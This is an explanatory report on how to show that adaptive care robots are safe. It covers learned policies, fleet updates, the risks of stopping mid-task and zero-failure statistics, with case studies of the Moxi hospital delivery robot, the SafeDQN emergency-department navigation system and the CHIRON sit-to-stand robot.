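# Safety of adaptive robots in hospitals and care homes

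## Adaptive robots in care, and why hospitals differ from roads and factories

Hospitals and care homes have for decades used powered machines such as adjustable beds, ceiling hoists, and surgical robots that copy a surgeon's hand movements at a smaller scale. A person directs each movement of these machines, or an engineer programmed it in advance. An adaptive robot changes what it does in response to conditions its designers did not list individually. Companies and university laboratories are building these robots to carry medicines and linen, to help people stand, dress and eat, and to perform parts of operations.

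Ageing populations and staff shortages drive much of the interest in care robots, but most of these robots are at an early stage. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots in clinical care, found that most systems still work in narrow settings, rely on fixed behaviours or need a clinician's close control.

It is harder to show that an adaptive robot is safe than to show that a hoist is. An engineer can read the hoist's control program, work out the worst it could do, and test that. Nobody can read an adaptive robot's learned function in the same way, so most of the evidence has to come from watching the robot act. Someone then has to argue that it will act the same way with other patients, on other wards and after the next software update. Makers of driverless cars and factory robots have had more practice at this task. Some of what they have learned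 applies to a hospital ward, but much of it does not.

### Policies and the ways they change

A policy is the learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. Many times a second, the robot's computer feeds the policy camera images, joint angles and gripper forces, and the policy returns numbers, such as how fast each joint should move next. The function contains parameters, often millions, whose values come from training. In imitation learning, engineers record people doing the task and adjust the parameters until the policy's output resembles what the people did. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries out actions, usually in simulation, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour actions that scored well. With either method, no engineer writes code telling the robot to slow down when a resident leans to the left. The robot may well do so, but engineers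 have to test whether it does.

The word "adaptive" covers three arrangements with very different consequences for testing. One is a frozen policy, whose parameters do not change in use, though the robot's actions still vary with what it senses. Such a robot can steer around a bed it has never encountered, and will do the same the next day if conditions are the same. Test results therefore stay valid for as long as the conditions hold. They become less reliable under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those in which it is used, such as a shinier floor, a thicker blanket or a resident with a tremor.

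Online adaptation means that a robot changes its policy or plan while it is working. Suppose a resident's knees buckle two mornings in a row, and the robot's software responds by slowing its lift for her. A good carer might do the same, but the robot no longer behaves as it did when it was tested. Two robots that were identical when they left the factory may behave differently a month later. Engineers can still test the procedure that makes the changes and limit how far the changes go, but they cannot test every policy it might produce.

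A fleet update is a new policy trained on data from many deployed robots and then sent to all of them. It has a date and a version number, so the maker can test the new policy before release, which online adaptation does not allow. The old policy's record, however, does not carry over to the new one. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing structured safety arguments, test results support a reliability claim only if the tests ran on the same version of the software. For learned components, according to the guide, data from earlier versions is probably unusable because nobody can explain the models well enough to say which results still apply. A faulty update can also give every robot in a hospital the same fault overnight. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes how participants compared one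 bad driver with a whole fleet of vehicles that choose unsafe actions because of a single fault in their decision-making.

### Factory floor, road and ward

| | Factory floor | Road | Ward or care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present | Trained adult workers | Everyone, though many sit inside vehicles with belts and airbags | Patients and residents, many of them frail, confused or sedated; staff; relatives |
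| Physical contact | A fault in most tasks | A fault | Often the task itself |
| How far rules fix behaviour | Almost completely: the operator sets the layout and the work steps | Largely: traffic law, signals and lane markings, which people sometimes ignore | Partly: care plans and protocols, which staff set aside when a patient's needs change |
| How quickly priorities change | Between shifts or production runs | In seconds, but the goal of arriving without a crash stays the same | In seconds, and the goal itself may change |
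| Whether stopping is safe | Usually | Often, and more so at the roadside | Depends on the moment |
| Comparable test experience | Many repeats of one cycle | Hundreds of millions of miles, with crashes per mile as a common measure | Few repeats, with different bodies, rooms and tasks |

Contact is the difference that changes the engineering most. Engineers developing a driving policy can treat every touch as a failure, which gives them an unambiguous event to count and train against. A robot that guides an arm into a sleeve has to touch the arm, so "no collisions" cannot be its safety requirement. Its safety depends on where it pushes, in which direction and how hard, and a force that is acceptable for one shoulder may injure another.

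An ordinary mistake by a robot can do more harm when the people around it are frail. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop gave the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of a person who needs assistance. They also pointed out that each new patient might fall outside the data on which a clinical system was trained. Distribution shift is therefore normal on a ward, where residents arrive and leave, and the same resident may be steady in the morning and weak by evening.

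Priorities in care shift in a way that has no close parallel on the road. A robot carrying antibiotics is doing urgent work, but if an alarm sounds two rooms away, the most useful thing it can do is get out of the corridor. A woman with dementia who agreed at nine o'clock to get dressed may refuse five minutes later, and it would then be wrong for a robot to continue dressing her, even if it were performing the task correctly.

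The people around the robot may also treat it badly. *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care* (Harmsen, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 focus groups and 20 interviews in the Netherlands with 57 people: 32 care professionals, 14 family caregivers, seven people with intellectual disabilities and four with dementia. They discussed a planned social robot that would talk, remind and comfort. Participants wanted it to withstand rough use, collisions and aggression. Care professionals explained that anything new can provoke unexpected behaviour in the people they look after, including attacks on the robot. Because the robot does not exist yet, the study cannot show how often such attacks would happen. But these expectations come from people with years of experience of the residents, and they describe conditions that a test with cooperative volunteers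 would miss. A policy trained only on people who hold still would also lack examples of rough treatment, such as someone hanging on the robot's arm.

The same participants strongly opposed robots that feed or bathe people, partly for reasons of dignity and warmth. Professionals also raised a safety concern, giving the example of a resident who chokes during dinner.

### When stopping does harm

A safe state is a condition the robot can enter, such as standing still, in which it causes no further harm. Much of machine safety depends on having one. If a worker opens the gate of a robot cell, the arm stops, and the worst result is usually a lost part and some lost time. A driverless car has a weaker version of this. It can pull over, and even stopping in the traffic lane is often better than driving on, although another vehicle may run into it.

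In care, stopping can become unsafe in the middle of a task. A delivery robot that detects something unusual and halts in a doorway can block a team bringing a defibrillator to a patient whose heart has stopped, and the team then has to drag it aside. A robot may also be taking part of a person's weight as they rise from a chair. If it freezes when their hips are off the seat and their knees are bent, they have to hold a squat that they needed help to get through; if it releases its grip, they fall. Lowering them back to the seat is probably the best course, but that controlled movement needs working sensors and motors. In surgery, an instrument that freezes while holding tissue pulls on it, because the tissue moves as the patient breathes and the instrument does not. Opening the jaws may be worse if they were holding a bleeding vessel closed.

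Robots on two legs have forced engineers to treat this problem formally. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, start from the observation that an industrial arm bolted to the floor can simply lose power, whereas a humanoid that loses power falls over. Its emergency stop has to be a movement. A fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to what car engineers call a minimum risk condition, in this case standing with both feet firmly on the ground. Whether that works depends on the robot's posture and motion at the moment somebody presses the button. For a state x, they define

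V(x) is the probability that the fallback controller, starting from x, reaches the final pose within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit.

The robot is safely stoppable in state x if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. Sun and colleagues estimated V by replaying recorded states in simulation, triggering the fallback and noting whether it succeeded. They then trained a runtime monitor, a separate component that tracks the robot in use and blocks or stops unsafe actions. The monitor starts the fallback before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely. It worked on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

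The definition needs one large change before it can apply to care. Every failure on the list concerns the robot's own body and what it bumps into. For a robot that helps people stand, the state x has to include the person, and the list of failures has to include the person's fall. Otherwise, a robot that had just dropped someone could still count as safe because it was standing still on both feet. The simulation would then also have to predict how a frightened eighty-year-old reacts when the robot supporting her under the arms stops moving, which is much harder to model than a robot's joints.

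Stopping a robot can cause problems even when it isn't holding anyone. The care professionals whom Harmsen and colleagues interviewed wanted an emergency shut-down, but those who worked with people with dementia warned that an immediate one could confuse residents. They suggested having the robot announce that it is going to sleep. They also expected agitated residents to press buttons impulsively, and professionals wanted the emergency shut-down to be hidden or to require staff authorisation. In a factory, by contrast, the stop button is large, red and within everyone's reach. Hiding the button helps prevent residents from pressing it by accident, but it also delays a visiting relative who sees something going wrong.

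### What a run without failures proves

Makers often report that a robot completed some number of trials without a failure. How much this proves follows from a short calculation. Suppose the robot fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent of one another. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, and by the usual convention one rules out any value of p that would have given the clean run a chance below 5%. The largest value left standing satisfies

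(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate p still compatible, at 95% confidence, with n trials and no failures. It satisfies ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05)/n, which is about −3/n. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. A hundred lower the limit to about 3%, and a thousand to about 0.3%.

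The calculation became well known through driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, used the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show that it did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour about 12.5 years. Estimating an actual death rate of that size to within 20% would take some 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. The report concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

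Ten years later, the robotaxi company Waymo has nearly covered the smaller distance, with published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with the 58 expected at the rate for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. Crashes with any injury were 82% lower. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the American insurers' road safety institute, IIHS, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

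This is strong evidence, but its limits matter for care. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because its cars have not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. The convincing results are for more common events, which require far fewer miles. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure formula gives a required distance of about 4 million miles. The figures also average over many software releases, and Waymo relies on a separate safety review to decide whether a particular new release is ready. Finally, calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and IIHS could do it only for Waymo because the other companies did not publish how far their cars had driven.

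A care robot's failures are most naturally counted per task. If a robot helps twenty residents of a home to stand, eight times a day each, it assists 160 stands a day and 58,400 a year. A hundred trials without a failure would be compatible with a 3% failure rate, or nearly five failures a day in this home. To show with 95% confidence that the home should expect less than one failure a year, the maker would need about 175,000 trials without a failure, as many stands as the home would see in three years.

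These numbers are easier to reach than those for roads, since a hundred such homes would produce 175,000 stands in eleven days. But the robot would already be working with residents while that evidence was collected, and the formula applies only if the stands resemble one another. Suppose a maker runs 300 clean trials with ten volunteers. If failures strike at random, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Because bodies vary, it is more prudent to assume that failures depend on the person, for example on a stiff hip that the policy handles badly every time. The number of independent trials is then closer to ten than to 300, and the robot might still fail with up to a quarter of the people it meets.

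### Four problems of assurance

Showing that an adaptive robot is safe on a ward involves four problems, none of them specific to one manufacturer or one kind of task.

Nobody can list all the requirements for a care robot. An engineer can specify that the robot must not let go of a person who is half standing, but a resident may panic and want to be let go. Regulators see the same difficulty in much simpler settings. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies on robots that inspect railways, nuclear sites and piers. One challenge it records is ensuring that the description of a robot's operating conditions is complete and correct. If that is hard for a sealed room containing radioactive material, which has a floor plan and no visitors, then listing everything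 that may happen in a dementia unit is out of reach. The robot therefore needs some acceptable response to situations that the requirements don't cover.

Robots are tested in conditions that differ from those in which they are used. Participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop noted that testing and simulation offer no formal guarantees, lack good measures of coverage, and may have little relevance to the place of deployment. In care, the need for consent also biases the evidence. Researchers tend to begin with healthy volunteers and move to patients who can understand and agree, so there is least evidence about the people whom a mistake would hurt most. The same selection affects studies with no physical risk. Harmsen and colleagues asked about long-term care, but the four people with dementia who could take part were all living independently when the study began.

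Safety evidence expires when a robot's policy changes, unless the old record is allowed to count for something. Statisticians have worked out how much it can count. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a few beliefs that they can defend, considers every prior probability distribution that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these would give. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao et al., 2020) applied the method to the claim that a driverless car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The original version needed 69 million miles without a death. A new version then needed 170 million miles of its own, even though the old one had already driven its 69 million and the assessor was 80% confident that the new one was safer. The new version needed more because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking that the engineers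 had met their goal with the original, but only the weaker belief that the new one was probably an improvement. Had the assessor been certain of the improvement, the old miles would have counted in full.

A more recent calculation, in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), gives a discount that may be easier to accept. Its example is a car that has driven through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, based on figures in which adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. In this example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 clean summer ones. Past a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor's own assumptions cap the confidence it can support. The car's software does not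 change, and the paper leaves updates to future work. A retrained care policy, or an old policy moved from a surgical ward to a dementia unit, would have no comparable statistics to support it, and it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence that the change made things no worse.

Human takeover may come too late. The regulators' workshop that Abeywickrama and colleagues describe called for guarantees that operators can intervene when needed, but it also listed reduced situational awareness as a difficulty, since people who are not doing a task lose track of it. This already happens to drivers of partially automated cars. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising leads to fatigue and that many drivers trust the system too much. A fall from half standing takes about a second, in which a nurse across the room would have to look up, understand what is happening and reach the resident.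 A runtime monitor reacts faster, but it also has to distinguish a resident who is collapsing from one who has decided to sit down again, and nobody can tell it which is happening in time.

### What hospitals have in their favour

Hospitals are arguably better places than roads for machines whose safety is still uncertain. Hospital robots work among people trained to notice when something is wrong with a patient, whereas a robotaxi that meets a situation outside its training is surrounded by strangers. Wu and colleagues describe nurses, technicians and therapists who position patients, watch for discomfort and supply context that a robot misses, while clinicians supervise and step in when something unexpected happens. Indoor robots also move slowly. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a robot moving at one metre a second, a slow walking pace, has about 180 times less energy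 per kilogram than a car at 30 miles an hour. Hospitals also have systems for reporting falls, drug errors and near misses, which give them a way to learn from small failures before a large one happens.

How much each safeguard helps depends on the task. Low speed makes a delivery robot in a corridor much safer, but it does little for a person half out of a chair, because the energy that injures them in a fall comes from their own weight. Trained staff protect patients best where a clinician is already beside them, as in an operating theatre or an ultrasound room. They protect patients least in a care home at night, where a shortage of staff is one of the main reasons for wanting the robot. Incident reports are useful only if somebody also counts how often the robot did the task, and IIHS found that this kind of count was missing from the data on driverless cars.

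These advantages support a cautious start more than a general release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) uses the term "confidence bootstrapping" for an approach that Bishop and colleagues have proposed for cars. A small first deployment limits the harm that a bad system could do, and each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat larger deployment. A hospital could do the same, starting with one ward, day shifts only and a nurse within arm's reach, and expanding use as the safety record grows. This approach depends on the record still applying to the robot in use. If the maker sends out a retrained policy every month, the hospital may never get far beyond the first ward, or it will expand use based on evidence about a robot it no longer has.

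## Delivery robots in hospital corridors and emergency departments

Much of the work in a hospital is carrying things. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes a medical assistant at a cancer centre in Indiana who used to make 10 to 15 trips a day with specimens. Hospitals now use robots for such trips and for moving empty beds between floors. A delivery robot never supports a patient's weight, so most of its mistakes only waste time. But it can run into someone, deliver a drug late or block a resuscitation team.

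One of the largest fleets consists of Moxi robots, which have wheels and an arm and are made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas. Serve Robotics, which operates more than 2,000 food delivery robots on American pavements, bought Diligent in January 2026. When it announced the deal, Serve Robotics (2026) reported nearly 100 Moxi robots in over 25 US hospitals and over 1.25 million completed deliveries.

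### How Moxi gets around

Moxi is four feet tall and weighs 300 pounds (136 kg), according to the American Hospital Association's *Collaborative Robot Aims to Ease Stress on Nurses*. It carries medicines, laboratory samples, supplies and light equipment. Robotics 24/7's *Diligent Robotics humanoid MMR performs one million deliveries* reports that each task takes 20 to 26 minutes on average. When Moxi comes to a new hospital, it first maps the floors.

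Diligent kept the arm's work simple in early versions of Moxi. Andrea Thomaz, the company's chief executive, told IEEE Spectrum early in the COVID-19 pandemic that staff taught the robot each supply room separately. Moxi used visual cues to locate itself, then reached for bins that rarely moved. After each grasp, its software compared the sensor readings with those of a successful grasp, and the robot tried again if they did not match.

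Moxi holds its right wrist up to the badge reader at locked doors. Lifts are harder, because the robot has to press the right button and then enter a small space where people are moving. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Moxi could already use lifts at other hospitals when it arrived at Elmhurst, near Chicago, but staff there still had to train it to use theirs. In the meantime, it waited by the lift and asked aloud for help. Two years later, Diligent Robotics (2024) announced that the fleet had completed 110,000 lift rides "without human intervention" and was adding more than 20,000 a month. Diligent did not give the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

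It is less clear what happens when Moxi gets stuck. In its annual report for 2025, Serve Robotics says that remote supervisors watch its pavement robots over video and help them at road crossings or when they cannot find a way through, but for Moxi it mentions only autonomous operation. Diligent expects the new version to handle more situations on its own, which implies that the older one sometimes needed a person's help. The company does not say how often this happened, who helped or how quickly they responded.

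### People in the corridor

Before launching Moxi commercially, Diligent tested it in four hospitals for a total of more than 120 days. The designers expected it to deal mainly with nurses and doctors because it left supplies outside patients' rooms. Within two weeks, patients and visitors were approaching it far more than planned. Families came to see the robot on a grandmother's ward. In a Houston hospital, people who wanted selfies regularly delayed it for 10 or 15 minutes on one skyway, while a corridor two floors down was always empty. Thomaz's answer was to plan routes by time of day and keep Moxi away from the cafeteria at noon.

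These observations concern people delaying the robot. A robot in the middle of a group taking selfies presumably delays other people too, but the trial was meant to find useful tasks, and Thomaz gave no figures for obstruction. A nurse who loses five seconds walking around Moxi is unlikely to file an incident report, so an observer would have to record how long staff wait behind the robot, how often they push it aside and whether they were on their way to something urgent. Over a year, these delays could take up a substantial amount of staff time, and in rare cases a short delay could matter a great deal to a patient.

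### What the companies have disclosed about safety

Carilion Clinic, a health system that uses Moxi, says on its website that the robot "won't bump into people", but gives no data. Serve makes a more careful claim in its annual report, which lists obstacle detection, automatic emergency braking and a mechanical brake that stops a robot if its power or computer fails. If Moxi has the same brake and its computer fails in a doorway, the 136 kg robot would block the doorway until somebody moved it.

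Serve also states that it has had no "material safety incidents" to date. It does not define "material", and the statement covers the whole company, whose robots mostly work on pavements. It is unclear whether the statement includes Moxi's earlier years, because Serve bought Diligent only in January 2026. According to the same report, Serve tests its robots extensively before commercial launch, sometimes with customers, but cannot be sure of finding every problem. Serve adds that no long-term trials have confirmed that its products benefit customers.

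Neither company gives a count of collisions, injuries, near misses or blocked corridors in its announcements or in the annual report's account of safety, so outsiders cannot calculate a rate of harm from these documents. Nor do the companies describe the tests that a software update must pass before it reaches a hospital. Either company may keep such records privately, and a hospital could make access to them a condition of its contract.

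### What 1.25 million deliveries could prove

If none of Moxi's 1.25 million deliveries had caused a particular harm, such as a broken bone, the upper limit on the rate of that harm would be 2.4 per million deliveries at 95% confidence (roughly 3 divided by the number of deliveries). The fleet took about three years to make these deliveries, according to GamesBeat's *Diligent Robotics unveils Moxi 2.0 mobile robots for workplaces*, so the record would still be compatible with about one such injury a year across the fleet. For a hospital with three robots, that would be a low risk.

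This result depends on several conditions. The first is that somebody would have recorded the harm. If staff report only a fraction q of such events, an empty incident log limits the rate of reported events, and the bound on the true rate becomes

p ≤ 3 / (q × n).

A broken bone would almost certainly be logged, so q is close to 1. For a delayed resuscitation team, q might be one in ten, which would raise the bound to 24 per million.

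Deliveries may also be the wrong thing to count, because most never bring the robot near an emergency. If one in a thousand does, the 1.25 million deliveries include only 1,250 such encounters, and a record with no obstructions would still be consistent with Moxi obstructing the team in about one encounter out of 400. The published figure also covers completed deliveries, so it might exclude a run that ended with a nurse dragging the robot out of a doorway. It is a rounded milestone that Diligent was already using in October 2025, three months before Serve's announcement.

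Matsumoto and Riek (2024), in *Telepresence Robots for Dynamic, Safety-Critical Environments*, note that emergency departments vary considerably in their patients, space and noise levels. If failures depend mostly on the building, for example on a blind corner next to a ward's entrance, the record is closer to 25 trials than to 1.25 million. A clean record in 25 hospitals would leave up to an 11% chance that the next one has such a corner.

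### Moxi 2.0 and the fleet update

In August 2026, Diligent began to roll out Moxi 2.0, with Children's Hospital Los Angeles among the first sites. The new robot has ten times the onboard computing power of its predecessor and, according to Diligent Robotics (2026), interprets its surroundings 10 to 15 times faster. It also has what Diligent calls a Robotic World Model. In robotics, a world model is usually a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop, such as where a person pushing a trolley will be in two seconds. Diligent trains its model in the cloud on the fleet's recordings and says hospitals benefit "with every software update". Going by the announcement, the robots change through fleet updates rather than online adaptation, so each version could be tested before release.

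Thomaz said in the announcement that the first Moxi "often had to move conservatively" to be safe in crowded corridors, and that the new one can move with more confidence without compromising safety. This may well be true, because a robot that understands a scene sooner can safely hesitate less. But the record of 1.25 million deliveries comes from the more cautious robot. If caution kept people safe, the record is weakest as evidence about the behaviour that Diligent has changed.

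The problem recurs with every update. If Diligent replaced the policy monthly, each version would make about 35,000 deliveries, the monthly average over the three years. Even if a version had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 86 per million deliveries, 36 times the bound for the whole record. Diligent has not announced how often it will release new versions. Less frequent updates would allow more evidence to build up on each version, but hospitals would wait longer for corrections to known faults.

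Diligent built the first Moxi on a mobile base from Fetch Robotics, whose later owner decided to wind down that business. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), Diligent can keep this base or switch to another, which could alter how the robot brakes and turns. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Diligent also plans to enter homes for older people. In *Welcoming Diligent Robotics*, Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, set the goal of a single autonomy system for hospital and pavement robots, trained on data from both. The combined data would contain more rare events, and some of what a robot learns about crowds outdoors should be useful indoors. However, engineers would have to check that a change made for road crossings has not altered how Moxi behaves outside an operating theatre.

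### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The old version's record keeps some of its value only if tests before and during release give good reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

One such test is replay. Engineers feed the new policy the sensor recordings of past deliveries and compare its actions with those of the old one. The comparison is sound up to the first moment at which the two policies differ. After that, the recording no longer fits: a porter stepped aside because the old robot kept moving, and nobody knows what he would have done if it had stopped. Let d be the share of deliveries in which the policies differ at any point. Since deliveries in which they act identically also end identically, the failure rates satisfy

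p(new) ≤ p(old) + d.

If the policies differ in 1% of deliveries, there could be up to 10,000 additional failures per million, so replay alone cannot preserve a bound of 2.4. A retrained network's output will differ slightly for almost every input, and engineers have to decide which differences matter. Replay is more useful for finding the deliveries in which the robot's behaviour has changed, so that engineers can focus their other tests on them.

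Simulation, unlike replay, permits a closed-loop test, in which the policy's actions affect what happens next. An engineer can have a simulated resuscitation team meet the robot a thousand times, at every corner of a hospital's map, without risk to patients. Diligent already trains and tests Moxi in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, two simulators from the chip company Nvidia. The weak point is the simulated people. Thomaz told Robotics and Automation News that interactive environments "are the hardest to simulate". Serve has had similar trouble on pavements, where one of its robots froze in front of a pet baby goat, as its co-founder MJ Burk Chun recounted at a Fortune conference (2025). One way to check a simulator is to run the old policy in it as well. If the simulator cannot reproduce how often the old Moxi got stuck in a particular corridor, its predictions for the new policy deserve little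 weight.

In a staged release, the maker sends the update to a few robots first and compares them with the rest. Ten robots working for a month at the fleet's average rate would make about 3,500 deliveries. A month without failures would show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,200, which is far too weak a limit to show that the robots are safe from causing serious injuries. But a month would be enough to compare common events such as hard braking, stops in doorways and calls for help. If the old version needed help on 2% of deliveries, staff would expect about 70 calls from the ten robots, and 140 would be a clear warning. A staged release works only if the maker decides beforehand which results would halt it and can quickly restore the old version. Diligent named three of the first hospitals to receive Moxi 2.0, but its announcement gives no criteria for halting the release.

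If a separate runtime monitor stops the robot whenever something comes too close, and an update leaves that monitor unchanged, the monitor's past performance remains relevant after the update. Diligent states that all safety behaviours run on board the robot, so they do not depend on the hospital's Wi-Fi, but it does not explain whether they are separate from the learned model. Even an unchanged monitor would have to work in new situations if the updated robot approached people faster or from different directions.

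### Keeping out of the way in an emergency department

A robot that brakes in time to avoid a collision can still stop in the wrong place and be in the way. This matters most in emergency departments, where patients may lie in the corridors and staff have to push others through quickly. In *Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department*, Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a simulated robot to avoid places where staff were treating the most seriously ill patients. Their system, SafeDQN, is several years old, but it addresses a hazard that general obstacle avoidance misses.

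The system has to guess how ill a patient is from what a camera can see. Emergency staff had told the researchers that severely ill patients usually have more people around them, and the researchers added that those people tend to move faster. They combined the two in an acuity score, acuity being the severity and urgency of a patient's condition:

acuity score = v × P / (1 + T),

where v is the average speed of movement in a video clip, P is the largest number of people visible in it, and T is the number of patients under treatment in the department. One consequence is that the score of the same bedside scene falls by half when T rises from 9 to 19, although the patient is just as ill.

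The researchers knew of no existing dataset of real emergency department video, so they built their own by cutting 689 short clips from medical documentaries and similar videos on YouTube. A program counted the people in each clip, and the researchers used this count to label the patient as high acuity (139 clips) or low acuity (550). No clinician assessed the patients. The system therefore learned to avoid busy scenes, which are not always where the critically ill patients are. For example, a patient whose heart has just stopped may have nobody at the bedside yet, and staff will urgently need a clear corridor to get there.

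SafeDQN was trained by reinforcement learning on four small grid maps, each with five high-acuity and five low-acuity clips at random positions. A neural network estimated the total future reward of moving up, down, left or right, and the robot usually took the move with the highest estimate. Reaching the goal earned 1 point. The robot lost 0.04 points for an ordinary step, 0.15 for passing a low-acuity patient and 0.30 for passing a high-acuity (critically ill) patient. Setting these penalties means judging how long a detour is justified to avoid a patient. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, passing a high-acuity patient loses 0.26 points more than an ordinary step, which equals the penalty for 6.5 extra steps. A robot that maximises its score will therefore take a detour of six extra steps to avoid that patient, but not seven.

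Taylor and colleagues compared SafeDQN with a random walk and with A* and Dijkstra's algorithm, two standard methods for finding the shortest path. They ran each method 100 times and used two measures of movement in the clips. The table gives averages over the four maps and both measures, calculated from their results.

| Method | Steps to the goal | High-acuity penalties | Low-acuity penalties |
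|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 231.5 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| A* | 11.5 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Dijkstra | 11.4 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| SafeDQN | 11.4 | 0.06 | 0.75 |

SafeDQN passed high-acuity patients less often than the other methods, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gap comes from a single combination of map and movement measure, in which SafeDQN averaged 0.3 penalties, compared with 1.0 for A* and 1.5 for Dijkstra. SafeDQN also passed more low-acuity patients, which is a reasonable trade-off if the acuity labels are right. The paper also reports significantly shorter paths for SafeDQN, but the average lengths are nearly equal, and no method can find a path shorter than the true shortest one between the same two points.

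The comparison mainly shows that information about patients helps, because A* and Dijkstra received none. A fairer comparison would give Dijkstra's algorithm the same penalties as weights on the map. On a small, fully known grid, it would find the route with the lowest total penalty without any learning, and an engineer could inspect and correct the weights. Learning might be useful in a real department, where the robot cannot see around corners and patients move around, which they did not do in the simulation.

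Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that people and equipment would block a real robot's view, and that cameras in an emergency department raise privacy concerns. They planned a trial in a medical training centre, where a robot would bring supplies to students during practice sessions. Such a trial could have measured how often the robot interrupted treatment, which the simulation could not. In *Hospitals of the Future*, Taylor, Murakami and colleagues (2022), from the same group, studied the design of robots for emergency departments rather than testing navigation. In *Patient–Robot Co-Navigation of Crowded Hospital Environments*, Kodur and Kyrarini (2023) applied reinforcement learning to the harder task of having a robot guide a walking patient through a crowded hospital while staying in contact with them. A robot that brakes or swerves to avoid a trolley may pull the patient off balance.

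## A robot that helps people stand: hazard analysis and the safety case

A robot that helps someone out of a chair takes part of their weight from the first attempt. Showing that it is safe by testing alone would require 175,000 stands without incident, which no maker has before the first resident uses it, so the maker has to start from what could go wrong. Engineers list the hazards (situations that can lead to harm), set a requirement for each, and collect evidence that the robot meets it. A safety case is the structured written argument that connects the hazards, requirements and evidence and concludes that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

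### CHIRON and the people it was meant to help

CHIRON is a prototype modular robot that hangs from an overhead mounting. According to Shadow Robot Company's *Care at Home Using Intelligent Robotic Omni-Functional Nodes (CHIRON)*, the British innovation agency Innovate UK funded its development from 2016 to 2018, and the charity Designability led the work. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York then funded a study, led by Praminda Caleb-Solly, of how to make such a robot safe.

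The team ran workshops with care providers from hospitals and residential homes, held focus groups and interviewed occupational therapists. It wrote use cases based on this work, each a short account of a particular person using the robot for a specific purpose. *Training needs for future healthcare professionals using assistive robots* (Caleb-Solly, Sumpter and Kumar, 2021) describes three invented users. Amy, 76, lives at home after a hip fracture and wants to cross the room by herself. Arjun, 80, has had a stroke, and his son would like to help him out of bed without a second carer. Anna, 89, is practising standing and walking in hospital after a chest infection. Each case has variations, such as Anna running out of breath or Amy's cat walking in front of her.

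Care experts also identified hazards for the team, nine that start with the user and five that start with the robot. A user may let go suddenly because the phone rings, or may want to stop but be unable to let go because of arthritis. A sensor that detects hands on the handles is therefore not enough to determine whether the person wants to continue. Human carers avoid this problem by judging the person. In *Learning from Carers to inform the Design of Safe Physically Assistive Robots*, by Camilleri, Dogramadzi and Caleb-Solly, professional carers described how they assess an older person's trust, ability and willingness to cooperate.

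CHIRON's designers wanted a learned model to do a small part of that judging. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* reports that the team used the robot's sensor data to build preliminary models, which detected the stages of rising from a chair and the movement patterns of two people. Two people are enough to show that individuals differ, but far too few to show that a model would work for someone new. In *A machine learning model for predicting sit-to-stand trajectories*, Bennett, Kumar and Ruiz Garate (2022) extended the work to people with and without stroke, and concluded that they needed more trials for significant results.

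### Surveying the surroundings

Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), which the team used to turn its scenarios into requirements, came out of a failed attempt to analyse a different robot. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions held in 2011 on a planned robot waiter. The researchers asked how each of the robot's tasks might fail and identified many possible faults, such as slipping grippers and faulty arms. But they could not judge how serious a failure was without knowing what the robot would encounter. For example, a robot that crosses a room too fast may knock over a chair or a child, but children are not part of the task description "deliver a drink".

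They called encounters that are part of the robot's job mission interactions, and all others non-mission interactions. Other analysts had overlooked non-mission interactions too. The RobuWalker, an earlier robot for helping people stand, could drive itself across a room to a seated user, but its published hazard analysis did not cover anything that might be in its way.

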